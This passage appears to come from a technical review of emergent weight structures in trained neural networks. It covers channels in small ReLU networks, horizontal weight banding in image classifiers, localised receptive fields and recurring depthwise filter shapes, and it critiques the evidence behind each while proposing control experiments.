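A related result concerns networks that start from very small weights. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, describe what happens while all the weights are still close to zero. Training then mainly changes the direction of the weights, meaning their relative sizes and signs. The weights turn towards a direction that makes the following sum large for their total size:

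y₁f(x₁) + y₂f(x₂) + … + yₙf(xₙ)

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, and y is the correct answer. In a ReLU network without biases, when a direction makes this sum positive and no small turn can increase it, every hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal size, so both are strong or both are weak.

Kumar and Haupt also observed that many neurons end this stage with both their incoming and outgoing weights close to zero. Their earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, gives an example in which a network with 50 hidden neurons that square their input was trained on the outputs of a network with only two such neurons. Plain gradient descent made the weights sparse while they were still small, and the same sparse pattern remained 5,000 steps later, after the loss had fallen sharply.

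The sum that guides the weights contains both the inputs and the correct answers, so the data help determine the weights' direction. Kumar and Haupt argue that training then moves through a series of plateaus and brings in more neurons after each one. If the same happens in the networks of de Jong and colleagues, a harder task should produce a wider channel. Training on 2, 5 and 11 clusters would test this.

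### How to tell the explanations apart

The competition theory, dead neurons and weight balance lead to different expectations, which the table lists. These are inferences from the explanations, not published results. Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU that passes on a small fraction of each negative input, so its neurons do not go dead.

| Measurement | Competition | Dead neurons | Weight balance |
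|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming and outgoing shares match among active neurons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Active neurons split into strong and weak groups | Yes | No | No |
| The match persists with leaky ReLU | Yes | No | Yes |
| The match appears with large initial weights | No | No | No |

The most useful control is to check whether the active neurons alone split into two groups, because only competition predicts that split. One would remove every dead neuron, meaning one that outputs zero on all the training inputs, then balance the remaining neurons and compare their strengths with those in shuffled weights treated the same way. This requires only the saved weights and the training data. If two groups remain, dead neurons and weight balance are not enough to explain the channels. The direction-finding process that Kumar and Haupt describe could still explain them, so a further experiment would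 have to vary the data.

Channels should disappear under all three explanations when the initial weights are large, so this case does not distinguish between them. Competition requires weights that start small and grow. A dead neuron with large initial weights does not stand out as weak, and weight balance leaves large differences between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

### Counting reachable neurons

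A channel requires both a match at each neuron and strong connections between the strong neurons in one layer and those in the next. De Jong and colleagues checked for these connections by deleting the weaker ones, tracing the rest backwards from the output, and counting how many neurons in each layer they could still reach. The count stayed constant with random weights but fell significantly in trained networks.

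The random result is expected. If we delete half the connections at random in a network with layers of ten neurons, about five neurons in the last hidden layer still reach the output. A neuron one layer further back has five possible connections to those, and the chance that at least one survives is 97 per cent, so nearly all the neurons in earlier layers still reach the output too. The lower count in trained networks is good evidence that their large weights are not arranged at random.

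The first version of the preprint gives the cut-off for removing weak connections as the mean in the main text, but as the median in the methods and the figure caption. The choice can determine whether the channel is visible. In the example with five active and five dead neurons per layer, only 25 of the 100 weights between two layers are large. Cutting at the mean leaves only those 25, so the count is five. Cutting at the median leaves 50 weights, including 25 small ones. Each dead neuron then has a 98 per cent chance of keeping at least one outgoing connection, so the count is close to ten and the channel is invisible. With eight active neurons, the median cut works and gives a count of eight.

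A median cut can therefore miss a narrow channel while detecting a wide one. If the cut-off is the same for the whole network, the count also depends on the scale of each layer. Rescaling every neuron in a layer can make its incoming or outgoing weights so small that the cut removes all of them, even though the network still computes the same function. Balancing the network first and then removing a fixed fraction of each layer's weights would avoid this dependence on scale. Trying several fractions would address the problem of missing narrow channels.

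### Networks without channels

The theory predicts no channels if the initial weights are widely spread. The first version of the preprint compares weights drawn between −0.05 and 0.05 with weights drawn between −1 and 1. The second range is 20 times as wide, so the variance is 400 times as large, not 20 times as the preprint states. The standard deviations are 0.029 and 0.58. The revised version also tests intermediate standard deviations, from 0.03 to 0.6, with 30 networks at each value. That range includes 0.45, a common choice for ReLU layers of ten neurons.

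Of 50 networks with widely spread initial weights, 48 reached an accuracy above 90 per cent, and none of the 48 had channels. At the other extreme, 32 of 100 networks with small initial weights reached that accuracy, and all 32 had channels. Chance cannot explain the difference in channels (p = 4.6 × 10⁻²³), but the competition theory is only one of the three explanations that predict it.

The initialisation that prevented channels produced accurate networks in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for the one that allowed them. Channels are therefore unnecessary for this task, and the initialisation that prevents them is the better choice.

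De Jong and colleagues nevertheless suggest that channels may help learning, because among the networks with small initial weights, the successful ones had channels and the failed ones mostly did not. In the first version of the paper, only 3 of the 19 networks below 50 per cent accuracy had channels. In the revised version, channels were missing in networks below 20 per cent. A network that always answers "cluster 6" is right about 9 per cent of the time, so networks below 20 per cent had learned very little.

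A network that fails to learn is unlikely to form a channel. For example, if every neuron in one layer goes dead, no signal from the input reaches the output, and the weights into and before that layer receive no gradient and stop changing. Such a network has low accuracy and no channel, but the missing channel did not cause the low accuracy. The correlation between channels and accuracy therefore gives no reason to think that channels improve accuracy. One could test this by training one network that starts with a channel built into its weights and another that starts with equally strong but scattered connections, then comparing their accuracy.

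### Does the width alternate?

Later in training, the channel is supposed to become alternately narrower and wider from one layer to the next. To measure its width, de Jong and colleagues divide each neuron's r by the layer's total, so that the resulting numbers p sum to 1, and compute the Shannon entropy

S = −Σ p ln p

A larger entropy S means a wider channel. If ten neurons share the connectivity equally, S = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If five do, S ≈ 1.6, and if one neuron has all of it, S = 0.

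They then compute the change in entropy from each layer to the next and correlate neighbouring changes. After training, the correlation is negative, so a decrease tends to follow an increase. They interpret this as entropy alternating with a period of two layers.

But neighbouring changes are negatively correlated even if the layers' entropies are independent. Let the entropies of three successive layers be independent random numbers S₁, S₂ and S₃ with the same variance σ². The two changes are S₂ − S₁ and S₃ − S₂. Both contain S₂, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ². Each change has variance 2σ², so the correlation is −σ²/2σ² = −0.5. This happens because a layer with unusually high entropy usually has lower-entropy layers on either side, so a rise is followed by a fall.

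The table gives the correlations for four kinds of sequence. The correlation between layers falls off geometrically with distance in the second and third rows from the bottom, and in the first.

| Relation between neighbouring entropies | Correlation of adjacent changes | Correlation of changes two layers apart |
|---|---|---|
| Similar (correlation 0.5) | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| Independent | −0.5 | 0 |
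| Tending to alternate (correlation −0.5) | −0.75 | 0.38 |
| Strictly alternating | −1 | 1 |

Adjacent changes in width are negatively correlated even in the first row, where neighbouring layers tend to have similar widths. The negative sign that de Jong and colleagues cite is therefore not evidence of alternation. A correlation clearly below −0.5 between adjacent changes would be evidence, as would a clearly positive correlation between changes two layers apart. Each network has only ten layers in the channel, and so only nine changes, so an estimate from a single network has large uncertainty and data from several networks must be pooled.

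The weights of the untrained networks are independent, so the entropies should be nearly independent too, and adjacent changes in entropy should correlate at about −0.5. The baseline for a trained value is therefore about −0.5 rather than zero. The same baseline applies to the numerical solutions of the theory's equations, which start from random connectivities and undergo the same analysis.

De Jong and colleagues correlated changes in entropy because they expected the changes to be related, not the particular values. They acknowledge in their methods that a negative correlation between changes does not directly imply one between the entropies themselves. But their claimed mechanism, in which a narrow layer makes its neighbours wider, would produce a negative correlation between the entropies themselves. Correlating the entropies, after subtracting the average for each layer position, would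 be a simpler test with a baseline near zero.

### Channel width and active neurons

De Jong and colleagues studied activations as well as weights. For each layer, they found the input that activates the most neurons and called the number of neurons it activates the embedding dimension. Changes in entropy from layer to layer correlated strongly with changes in embedding dimension.

They call the result non-trivial because the number of neurons on at once depends on activations, while the entropy depends only on weights. The dead neurons make it less surprising. If k neurons in a layer are not dead and have similar strengths, the entropy is close to ln k, and at most k neurons can be on at once, so both measures rise and fall with k. The dead-neuron explanation therefore predicts the correlation. Repeating the analysis on layers with the same number of dead neurons would show whether any correlation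 remains.

Still, a weight pattern here does predict one property of the activations, roughly how many neurons a layer uses, though not which inputs activate them or what they encode. The number of active neurons also isn't really a dimension. Five neurons that always output multiples of the same value would count as five, although their activations all lie on one line. If ten neurons each respond to a different cluster, the count would be one because only one is on at a time, even though the activations point in ten different directions.

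This weakens the suggestion that channels help a network by repeatedly expanding and compressing its representation. Expanding a representation can make classes easier to separate, and compressing it can remove irrelevant detail, but neither follows from a change in the number of active neurons. The suggestion also depends on the alternation, and the sign of the correlation is not evidence for it.

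### Are the channels independent of the data?

Channels appeared in networks trained on clusters, digits, wine scores and house prices, so they are unlikely to reflect something peculiar to one data set. These experiments do not establish that channels form regardless of the data, because all the tasks have a learnable relation between inputs and answers and require a single number that is never negative.

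A better test would keep the inputs and scramble the answers, then replace the inputs with random numbers, then recentre the answers on zero. It should record the channel's width, meaning the number of neurons it contains, as well as its presence. Training might always produce a channel but the data might determine its width, which would then still provide information about the task. Selecting the better half of the networks is another difficulty, because the data also affect which networks succeed.

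### Lottery tickets, larger networks and AI security

De Jong and colleagues connect channels with "lottery tickets", small subnetworks of an untrained network that can reach about the accuracy of the whole network when trained alone from their original weights. Channels seem like natural candidates, but dead neurons would make the connection trivial. If a neuron outputs zero throughout training, deleting it beforehand changes neither the network's output nor any gradient on the training data. The remaining neurons then train exactly as they would have in the full network, so they automatically form a lottery ticket.

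A more informative experiment would delete the dead neurons, identify the strong neurons among the rest, restore their initial weights and train them alone. It would compare them with randomly chosen active neurons, using the same number in each layer. Better results for the strong neurons would show that the channel marks a useful subnetwork.

It is also uncertain whether channels occur outside these small networks. There appears to be no independent replication, and no published test on wide networks or transformers. The networks for the cluster data have only 1,010 weights. Wide layers start out much more uniform. When weights are drawn uniformly around zero, neurons' initial shares of the incoming weight typically differ from the average by 18 per cent in layers of ten neurons, and by about 2 per cent in layers of a thousand. Width also affects whether initial weights count as small.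 A standard deviation of 0.03 is far below the usual value for a ReLU layer of ten neurons, but about the usual value for a layer of 2,200.

According to the preprint, the results extend to transformers because their output can be written as a sum over paths. But attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and connections that skip layers let signals bypass any particular neuron. The formula with one fixed weight per step does not cover this, so the claim needs a new derivation and an experiment.

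De Jong and colleagues argue that their work is relevant to AI security because emergent behaviour may lead to unpredictable capabilities. They ask whether emergent structures could give much larger models entirely new capabilities. Their experiments don't show a channel giving a network a new ability. On the cluster data, networks without channels learned the same task more reliably.

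## Horizontal bands in the last layers of image networks

The weights in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, three widely used image classifiers, form horizontal stripes. The stripes are so regular that Petrov, Voss and colleagues, who describe them in *Weight Banding* (2021), first took them for a bug. AlexNet, an older classifier, has none. When Petrov and colleagues turned the training images on their side and kept the rest of the data's properties fixed, the stripes turned too, so this pattern depends on the data. De Jong and colleagues never changed a single property of their data in this way. It is less clear whether the networks use the stripes for anything.

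### Convolution and global average pooling

A convolutional layer receives a stack of feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some feature occurs at each place in the image. A neuron in the layer has one filter, a small grid of perhaps 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 weights, for every incoming map. It applies the same filters at every place, which produces a new feature map:

h(x, y) = ReLU(b + Σ w_c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j))

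In this formula, a_c is incoming map c, w_c is the filter for that map, and b is the bias. The sum runs over all incoming maps and all positions (i, j) in the filter. Because the same weights apply at every position in the image, a neuron can detect sky directly above grass, but its weights don't distinguish the top of the image from the bottom.

Many classifiers then apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. Lin, Chen and Yan proposed this in *Network In Network* (2013) as a substitute for fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position in every map. Averaging has no weights, so it cannot overfit, and it makes the output less sensitive to where an object is. It also discards the arrangement of values within each map.

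### Three colours for hundreds of filters

A neuron in a late layer has hundreds of filters, too many to inspect one by one. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compress them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They arrange the weights in a table V, with a row for each position in the filter and a column for each incoming map, and approximate it as the product of two much smaller tables:

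V ≈ SF

F has three rows, called factors. Each factor is a recurring mixture of incoming maps, and S gives the amount of each factor at each position. Weights can be negative, so Voss and colleagues use a one-sided version, in which only one of the smaller tables must be non-negative. Displaying the three amounts as red, green and blue turns all of a neuron's filters into one small colour image.

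For a simplified example with two factors, take four incoming maps and three positions from the top to the bottom of a filter:

| Position | Weights for the four maps | Amount of factor (1, 1, 0, 0) | Amount of factor (0, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 |

If red stands for one factor and blue for the other, the top is red, the middle purple and the bottom blue. If the weights are similar across each row, the image has three horizontal stripes.

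The factorisation has no information about which positions are adjacent, so it cannot create the stripes. It can hide other structure, because three factors summarise hundreds of maps. A factor may also combine maps with opposite roles. For example, Voss and colleagues describe a neuron that detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, where one factor contains detectors for both directions of change. The colours show that two positions draw on different maps, but not what those maps respond to.

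The network's two symmetries, reordering and rescaling its feature maps, affect horizontal bands less than they affect channels. Reordering the maps moves whole filters without changing the positions inside them. Rescaling a map multiplies its filter by the same number at every position, so the stripes remain, although the factorisation may then assign them different colours. In an untrained layer, nothing makes weights in the same row alike.

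### Rotating the images

To find the cause, Petrov and colleagues built a simpler network with six groups of convolutions. Pooling layers between the groups shrink the maps by combining neighbouring values. Global average pooling at the end produces 512 numbers, which feed a fully connected layer with 1,001 outputs. They trained the network for 90 passes through ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs. It reliably developed bands in its last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually in the two layers before it.

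Training on images rotated by 90 degrees produced vertical bands. An error in the code, or a numerical quirk in how it handles rows and columns, would have left the bands horizontal, so the direction of the bands must come from the images.

The experiment does not identify which property of the images matters. Photographs usually have sky or ceiling above and ground below, whereas a left-right mirror image looks as natural as the original. In *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues averaged the ImageNet images and found a difference in brightness between the top and the bottom. They take the resemblance between this average image and the bands as confirmation that the data play a role. The rotation is much better evidence for that, and the resemblance alone cannot show that brightness is the cause. One could retrain after removing the brightness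 difference from the images, or after turning a random half of them upside down, which would remove every systematic difference between top and bottom but keep the vertical direction distinct from the horizontal.

The same article describes a pattern with a different origin. In ResNet-50, some layers halve the size of the feature maps by moving the filter two places at a time. With images 224 pixels wide, these layers use the border of zeros at the top and left of each map but skip the one at the right and bottom. The average filter in some of these layers becomes lopsided. Training on images 225 pixels wide removes the asymmetry, so it comes from how the filter's steps fit the size of the map and carries no information about the classification task.

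### Removing the pooling

Petrov and colleagues next removed global average pooling from the simplified network, so that the fully connected layer received all 7 × 7 positions in each map. The bands disappeared, but the layer also grew 49-fold, from about 0.5 million weights to 25 million, and the network overfitted the training images. Either the last layer's access to position or the change in how the network learned could have removed the bands.

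A smaller change helps to separate the two explanations. Averaging only along each row keeps the seven vertical positions and discards the horizontal ones, and it multiplies the number of weights by 7 instead of 49. The bands again disappeared from layer 5b, which makes the number of weights a less likely explanation. Clear bands were still visible in layer 5a, just before it. Petrov and colleagues found this surprising and describe the bands as reappearing there, but the bands may have stayed, since the unmodified network usually had them in that layer too.

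Several other changes to the simplified network left the bands in place. Petrov and colleagues then repeated the two effective interventions on the well-known architectures, training each from scratch.

| Network | Normal training | Images rotated by 90 degrees | Final pooling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified network | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | No bands |
| InceptionV1 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | No bands |
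| ResNet50 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | Disputed |
| VGG19 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | Horizontal bands |

For ResNet50, Petrov and colleagues report that removing the pooling eliminates the bands. Rohin Shah, in his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought he could still see weaker bands in the same pictures. If he is right, the intervention clearly worked in only one of the three standard networks.

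A numerical measure would help to resolve such disagreements. One option is the share of the variance among the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter that lies between its rows. This share averages 25 per cent for independent random weights and is 100 per cent for perfectly horizontal stripes. Petrov and colleagues sorted the weights from their experiments into clusters to compare the types of banding, but their main argument relies on pictures.

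VGG19 has horizontal bands even though, in its standard form, it does not use global average pooling. Its last pooling step takes the maximum of each 2 × 2 block, which leaves a 7 × 7 grid of positions. The next layer has separate weights for each position, so the fully connected layers can use vertical position directly. Global average pooling seems to promote banding in some architectures, but it is not necessary for banding.

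### How a band could preserve vertical position

Petrov and colleagues suggest that banding preserves spatial information that pooling would otherwise discard. AlexNet, which has no bands, fits this idea. The weights of its first fully connected layer vary strongly with vertical position, so it may not need bands to preserve that information. But AlexNet differs from the other networks in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the interventions.

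A small example, which is not from the article, shows how the mechanism could work. Take a column of six places, listed from top to bottom, with one feature map for sky and one for grass:

- In an upright image, the sky map is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the grass map is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1).
- In an upside-down image, the two maps are exchanged.

Each map has a mean of 0.5 in both images, so averaging these maps directly would make the images indistinguishable. Adding a neuron with a banded filter keeps them distinguishable after averaging. The neuron has weight 1 for sky in the place above, weight 1 for grass in the place below, and a bias of −1. It outputs (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) for the upright image, with a mean of 1/3, and zero everywhere for the upside-down image.

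ReLU is essential here. Without it, the neuron's average output would depend only on the averages of the incoming maps and the sum of each filter's weights, apart from effects at the edges, so the arrangement of weights inside the filter would make almost no difference. The example also shows that a band preserves information about what is above what, but not about height in the image.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it does not predict the results very precisely. If bands compensate for the loss of vertical position at the end of the network, they should be unnecessary when the final layer keeps vertical position. Yet they appeared in layer 5a of the network with row averaging, and in VGG19. The loss of some position in earlier pooling layers might explain these bands, but AlexNet also has earlier pooling layers and does not have bands.

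### Other ways to encode position

Later and parallel research shows that convolutional networks have other sources of information about position. Most of these networks use zero padding, which surrounds each feature map with zeros so that the network can apply filters at the edges. On a map of ones, a 3 × 3 filter of ones gives 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner, so the output shows where the border is. Further layers can carry this signal inwards.

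Islam, Jia and Bruce tested this in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) by training a small network to read position from the feature maps of trained networks, which they kept fixed. The small network did much worse when the main network, VGG16, had no zero padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that position information can help or hurt, depending on the task. In *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026), a drone's planning network performed about as well after the designers removed an explicit encoding of position, which they attribute to zero padding. Padding cannot explain the direction of the bands, though, because it is the same for rotated images.

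Information about position can also survive global average pooling. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues placed small photographs in one cell of a grid on a black background and trained a network to name the cell. The network ended in global average pooling, yet it was right every time, even with 49 cells. In another version, they randomly shuffled the pooled values, and accuracy on the 49 cells fell to 21 per cent. The network therefore encodes location in which feature maps have large averages.

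These networks had to learn location because it was their task, but Islam and colleagues could also recover it from a ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They kept that network fixed and trained a linear readout, followed by averaging. Identifying a cell requires its column as well as its row, so the network must preserve horizontal position too. Horizontal stripes are unlikely to encode it because they vary little from left to right. Even if bands do preserve vertical position, these networks probably also have other ways to preserve position through the pooling.

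Islam and colleagues also provide evidence that a network can depend on information about position. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, they identified the feature maps whose averages changed most when the image was mirrored. Setting the top 500 of 2,048 maps to zero reduced a score for the overlap between predicted and true regions from 74.0 to 64.7 per cent, while removing 500 random maps reduced it only to 70.5 per cent. However, mirroring tests left and right, and the bands concern top and bottom. Labelling pixels also requires information about position more obviously than classifying whole images does.

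### Do the networks use the bands?

Petrov and colleagues conclude from the rotation that banding encodes useful information in the weights, but the rotation shows only that the bands depend on the images. The team did not remove the bands from a trained network or measure what vertical information reaches its output, and they leave open whether banding is good or bad. They suggest that if position could pass through the network more efficiently, the feature maps might be free to encode relations between features.

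No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested banding directly. The closest is *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025), in which Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues averaged all the filters in each layer. In trained networks, unlike untrained ones, the average was usually almost symmetric about its centre. This is compatible with banding, because the asymmetries of a filter with a strong top row and one with a strong bottom row cancel out in the average.

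A direct test of whether the bands preserve vertical arrangement would need only a trained network and some images. It would flip the feature maps entering the last convolutional layer upside down, measure how much the pooled outputs change, and then repeat this with a left-right flip. Neither flip alters the averages of the incoming maps. If the bands do preserve vertical arrangement, the upside-down flip should change the outputs more.

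To test whether classification depends on the horizontal bands, one could replace each weight in the last layer with the average of its column in the filter, which removes all vertical variation. If the network uses that variation, accuracy should fall more than it does after removing an equally large random component from the same filters.

Retraining with restricted filters would show whether a network can do without bands. In *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025) trained networks with filters built from only three components: a uniform one, a left-right gradient and a top-bottom gradient. ResNet50 and VGG16 still reached 94 and 92 per cent of their normal accuracy. A modest extension would be to forbid vertical variation in the last layer alone and compare the result with forbidding horizontal variation there.

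## Localised and edge-like filters in image networks

Convolutional networks have small filters because their designers choose that size. In a fully connected network, each neuron in the first hidden layer has a weight for every pixel. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) showed that training can still give a neuron large weights in one small patch of the image and weights near zero elsewhere. They also identified the property of the images that causes this.

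### Learning local weights from scratch

Their images are synthetic, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and look like random blotches. In one class the pixels resemble each other over about a tenth of the image's width, and in the other over about a fifth, so the blotches are either fine or coarse. They are equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, which is the property of translation invariance. To make an image, Ingrosso and Goldt drew a smoothly varying field of Gaussian random numbers z and passed each one through a function ψ that levels off at both ends:

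x = ψ(gz) / Z(g)

Increasing the gain g pushes most pixels towards one of two extreme values and gives the blotches sharp edges. The image stays almost Gaussian when g is small. Dividing by Z(g) keeps the variance of each pixel at 1.

A network with 100 hidden neurons learned to tell two classes, one coarse and one fine, apart with more than 98 per cent accuracy. The incoming weights of a hidden neuron, arranged as an image, form its receptive field. About half the neurons detect the coarse class and developed localised receptive fields. The others detect the fine class, and their weights formed waves across the whole image.

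To measure localisation, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σw⁴ / (Σw²)²

A receptive field with a single nonzero weight has an IPR of 1, and one with equal weights on all 784 pixels has an IPR of 1/784. Random Gaussian weights give about 3/784, so the untrained baseline is close to zero. Reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change the IPR. But the IPR also doesn't depend on where the large weights are. Ten large weights scattered over the image give the same value as ten in one patch, so one still has to look at the receptive fields to see that the large weights are adjacent.

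In the most informative experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images in each class with new ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, so every pair of pixels was as strongly correlated as before. Only the higher-order statistics differed, including those that produce sharp edges. The same network reached a slightly lower accuracy on these images, and none of its receptive fields were localised. This control changed one property of the data and kept the architecture, task and optimiser the same, unlike the published experiments on channels.

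The localised fields also had similar shapes and together covered the image, much as a convolutional layer applies one filter at every position. A convolutional network trained on a one-dimensional version of the task learned filters of nearly the same shape, whether the filter size was set to 9 or 59 pixels.

However, Ingrosso and Goldt point out that fully connected networks trained on ordinary image classification don't develop this structure without help, such as pruning or special regularisation. Their experiment therefore shows that sharp-edged, translation-invariant images can produce local weights, but not that photographs will. The amount of data may be part of the reason, because they found that the higher-order statistics show a clear local structure only when estimated from many samples.

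### When localisation occurs

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out the mechanism for a network with a single ReLU neuron. Early in training, and with pixels of variance 1, the weight from pixel i changes approximately as

dwᵢ/dt ∝ φ(aᵢ) − [(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w]ᵢ

Here aᵢ is the correlation between pixel i and the neuron's total input across images of the coarse class. Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the fine and coarse classes. The subtracted term depends only on covariances and mainly limits the size of the weights. Localisation therefore depends on φ, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier.

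For Gaussian pixels, φ(a) is proportional to a, so doubling a pixel's correlation with the neuron doubles the growth of its weight. If every pixel is either −1 or 1, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies φ by about 2.4. The weights of pixels that already correlate well with the neuron then grow more than proportionally, and the large weights gather around those pixels. The theory of channels needs this kind of growth but does not derive it, whereas here it comes from the data.

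The relevant property of the pixels is their excess kurtosis. For values with mean zero, this is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, minus 3. Some examples show what it measures:

- A Gaussian pixel has an excess kurtosis of 0.
- A pixel that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half has −2, the lowest possible value.
- A pixel that is 0 nine times out of ten, and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal chance, has 7.

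Lufkin and colleagues argue that sufficiently negative excess kurtosis produces localised weights and sufficiently positive excess kurtosis prevents them. They trained the single neuron on two families of synthetic data, using 30 random starts for each of several kurtosis values. The IPR was close to 1 for negative excess kurtosis and close to 0 for positive, and it hardly varied between starts. Networks with ten hidden neurons behaved similarly, although some receptive fields stayed wave-like when the output weights could also change.

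In this model, every position in the image is equivalent in the data, so the random initial weights determine where a receptive field forms. In 26 of 28 random starts, the equation predicted exactly which pixel would have the largest weight. The shape of the weights, however, does carry information about the data.

Ingrosso and Goldt had suggested that training pushes neurons towards total inputs that are as non-Gaussian as possible. Lufkin and colleagues give a counterexample using elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. They prove that a single neuron trained on such data learns wave-like weights, under a mild condition on the covariances. For one such distribution, the neuron's total input has infinite kurtosis but the trained weights still form a sine wave, so a strongly non-Gaussian total input is not enough to produce localised weights.

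Similar localised receptive fields can also have different causes, so finding them does not prove which mechanism produced them. Independent component analysis, a standard method for splitting signals into independent parts, produced localised receptive fields on data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where the theory predicts that the neural network would not.

This theory explains why weights concentrate in one place, but it doesn't yet explain edge detectors. Its receptive fields are blobs with no preferred orientation, whereas many filters in the first layer of AlexNet respond to edges at a particular angle.

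### A few shapes in many networks

An edge detector has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. The two sides cancel on a uniform area but not at a boundary between light and dark. Researchers have long known that the first layers of image networks contain such filters, but filters in deeper layers seemed to have no recognisable shape.

Depthwise convolutional layers are an exception. An ordinary layer with 100 incoming and 100 outgoing feature maps has 10,000 filters, one for each pair of maps. A depthwise layer has one filter per map, so it would have 100, and a separate pointwise convolution then mixes the maps at each position. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, found that depthwise filters have clear, recurring shapes at almost every depth. Individual filters from ordinary layers looked unstructured to them, though the horizontal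 bands in the last layers of some image networks show that such filters can also have structure.

Their method has five steps:

1. Subtract the mean from each filter and scale it to length 1.
2. Train an autoencoder, a network that here compresses each filter to a single number between 0 and 1 and then reconstructs the filter from that number. Babaiee and colleagues used over a million filters of each size, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7.
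3. Feed evenly spaced numbers into the reconstructing half, which gives a continuous series of typical filters.
4. Label the stretches of this series by eye.
5. Compare each real filter with 10,000 reconstructions and give it the label of the best match, provided the match is close enough.

Cosine similarity, the inner product of two filters scaled to length 1, measures how close the filters are. The minimum similarity was 0.7 for 7 × 7 filters and 0.8 for 5 × 5 filters.

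The most common shape is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider one. It has a positive centre and a negative surround, or the reverse. Its first derivative is edge-like, and its second derivative, the rarest shape, has a central stripe with the opposite sign on both sides. Neuroscientists use the same functions to model cells in the retina and visual cortex. Another common shape is a cross, for which Babaiee and colleagues suggest the formula

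exp(−x²/2σ²) + exp(−y²/2σ²)

where x and y are the distances from the centre and σ sets the width of the arms. The sum is 2 at the centre, about 1 far out along the arms and nearly 0 in the corners. The real crosses have an even stronger centre, so the formula is only approximate.

| Architecture | Filter size | Share of filters matched, across versions |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 7 × 7 | 82–98% |
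| ConvNeXt | 7 × 7 | 87–95% |
| HorNet | 7 × 7 | 69–81% |
| MogaNet | 7 × 7 | 55–84% |
| ConvMixer | 7 × 7 | 57–58% |
| EfficientNet | 5 × 5 | 50–78% |

The paper's headline figures, over 95 per cent for ConvNeXtV2 and over 90 per cent for ConvNeXt, hold for many versions of these models but not for the largest ones.

These shares are too large to be due to chance. If the 49 weights of a filter were independent random numbers, fewer than one filter in 5,000 would be close enough to any of the 10,000 reconstructions to count as a match. A stricter baseline would use smooth random filters, in which neighbouring weights are similar. These would match far more often, because smoothness rules out most possible shapes, so comparing the trained filters with them would show how much of the result is due to smoothness alone.

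In Babaiee and colleagues' figures for ConvNeXtV2 networks trained only on the standard ImageNet set, the share of matched filters falls as accuracy rises. The tiny version has 83.0 per cent accuracy and 97 per cent of its filters matched, the large version 84.3 and 91 per cent, and the huge version 86.3 and 82 per cent. This is the opposite of the pattern they suggest, in which better networks have clearer filter shapes.

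They also tested whether the shapes depend on the data. A ConvMixer trained on only ten ImageNet classes, for 200 passes and without regularisation, developed no clear shapes, and neither did one trained on CIFAR-10, a small set of photographs in ten categories. They take this as a hint that the shapes depend on varied data and on learning general features of images instead of memorising them. But ten classes are about 1 per cent of ImageNet, so 200 passes through them involve only about as many training steps as two passes through the whole set. In the full training run, the shapes were still rare after five passes. Training without regularisation presumably also means without weight decay, which would have shrunk what was left of the random starting weights. One would have to match the number of steps and the weight decay before attributing the result to a lack of variety.

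The evidence about seeds is stronger. Two EfficientNet-B4 networks trained from different seeds had similar proportions of each shape in each layer. Both also had an unusual group of square shapes in the same layer, as did the standard published version.

RepLKNet-XL has unusually large filters of 27 × 27 weights, but in the examples that Babaiee and colleagues show, the differences of Gaussians occupy only a small area in the middle. The filters had room for much broader patterns, so training must have produced this localisation. However, Babaiee and colleagues show only a selection of filters, and they do not report how many have this pattern.

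### Eight master filters

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues challenge the common view that filters become more specialised with depth. They took depthwise filters from networks trained on one data set and kept the filters' weights fixed while training networks on another data set. These networks performed well.

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) is a much larger collection, with over 1.4 billion 3 × 3 filters from hundreds of networks, grouped by task, data set and architecture. The filters were fairly similar across most of these groups, but the most specialised ones were in the last layers.

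The two findings are compatible because a filter can be general even if the features it helps to compute are not. A depthwise filter determines only how one map's values at neighbouring positions combine, while the pointwise weights determine which maps to mix. If the pointwise weights adapt to the new data, a frozen filter can work well even though the features around it have changed completely.

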